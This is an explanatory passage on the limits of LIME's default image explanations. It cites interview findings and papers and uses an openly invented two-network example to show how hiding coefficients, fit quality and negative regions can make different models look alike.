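In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 21 of the 25 data scientists cared about which features came top, 19 about whether each feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 about the order of the top features. LIME's default picture shows only the top positive regions, without their order.

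Two very different explanations can therefore look identical. For example, LIME might explain the label "tabby" for two networks given the same photograph, and highlight the same five parts of the cat for both. The numbers below are invented.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of the five highlighted regions | 0.08 to 0.30 | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| Coefficient of a cushion, not highlighted | −0.01 | −0.20 |
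| Surrogate's R² | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Runs out of ten in which a typical highlighted region stays in the top five | 10 | 2 |

The picture for network A is a fair summary, but the one for network B shows five regions that are barely distinguishable from noise and omits the strongest influence, a cushion that counts against "tabby". Anyone who saw only the two pictures would conclude that the networks work in the same way.

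The default picture shows none of the numbers in the table, and even all four rows wouldn't reveal a bad segmentation or an unsuitable fill.

The negative regions are missing partly because of LIME's settings. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) notes that LIME can show the regions that most support a label, those that most oppose it, or those with the most influence in either direction. The last option would show the cushion on network B's map.

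However, adding numbers to explanations doesn't guarantee that people will understand them. In *Why model why?* (2020), six people who had never used such tools looked at LIME's output for tabular data, which includes bar charts. Five of them found the central graph hard to interpret. Their answers improved considerably after the interviewer explained what each graph meant.
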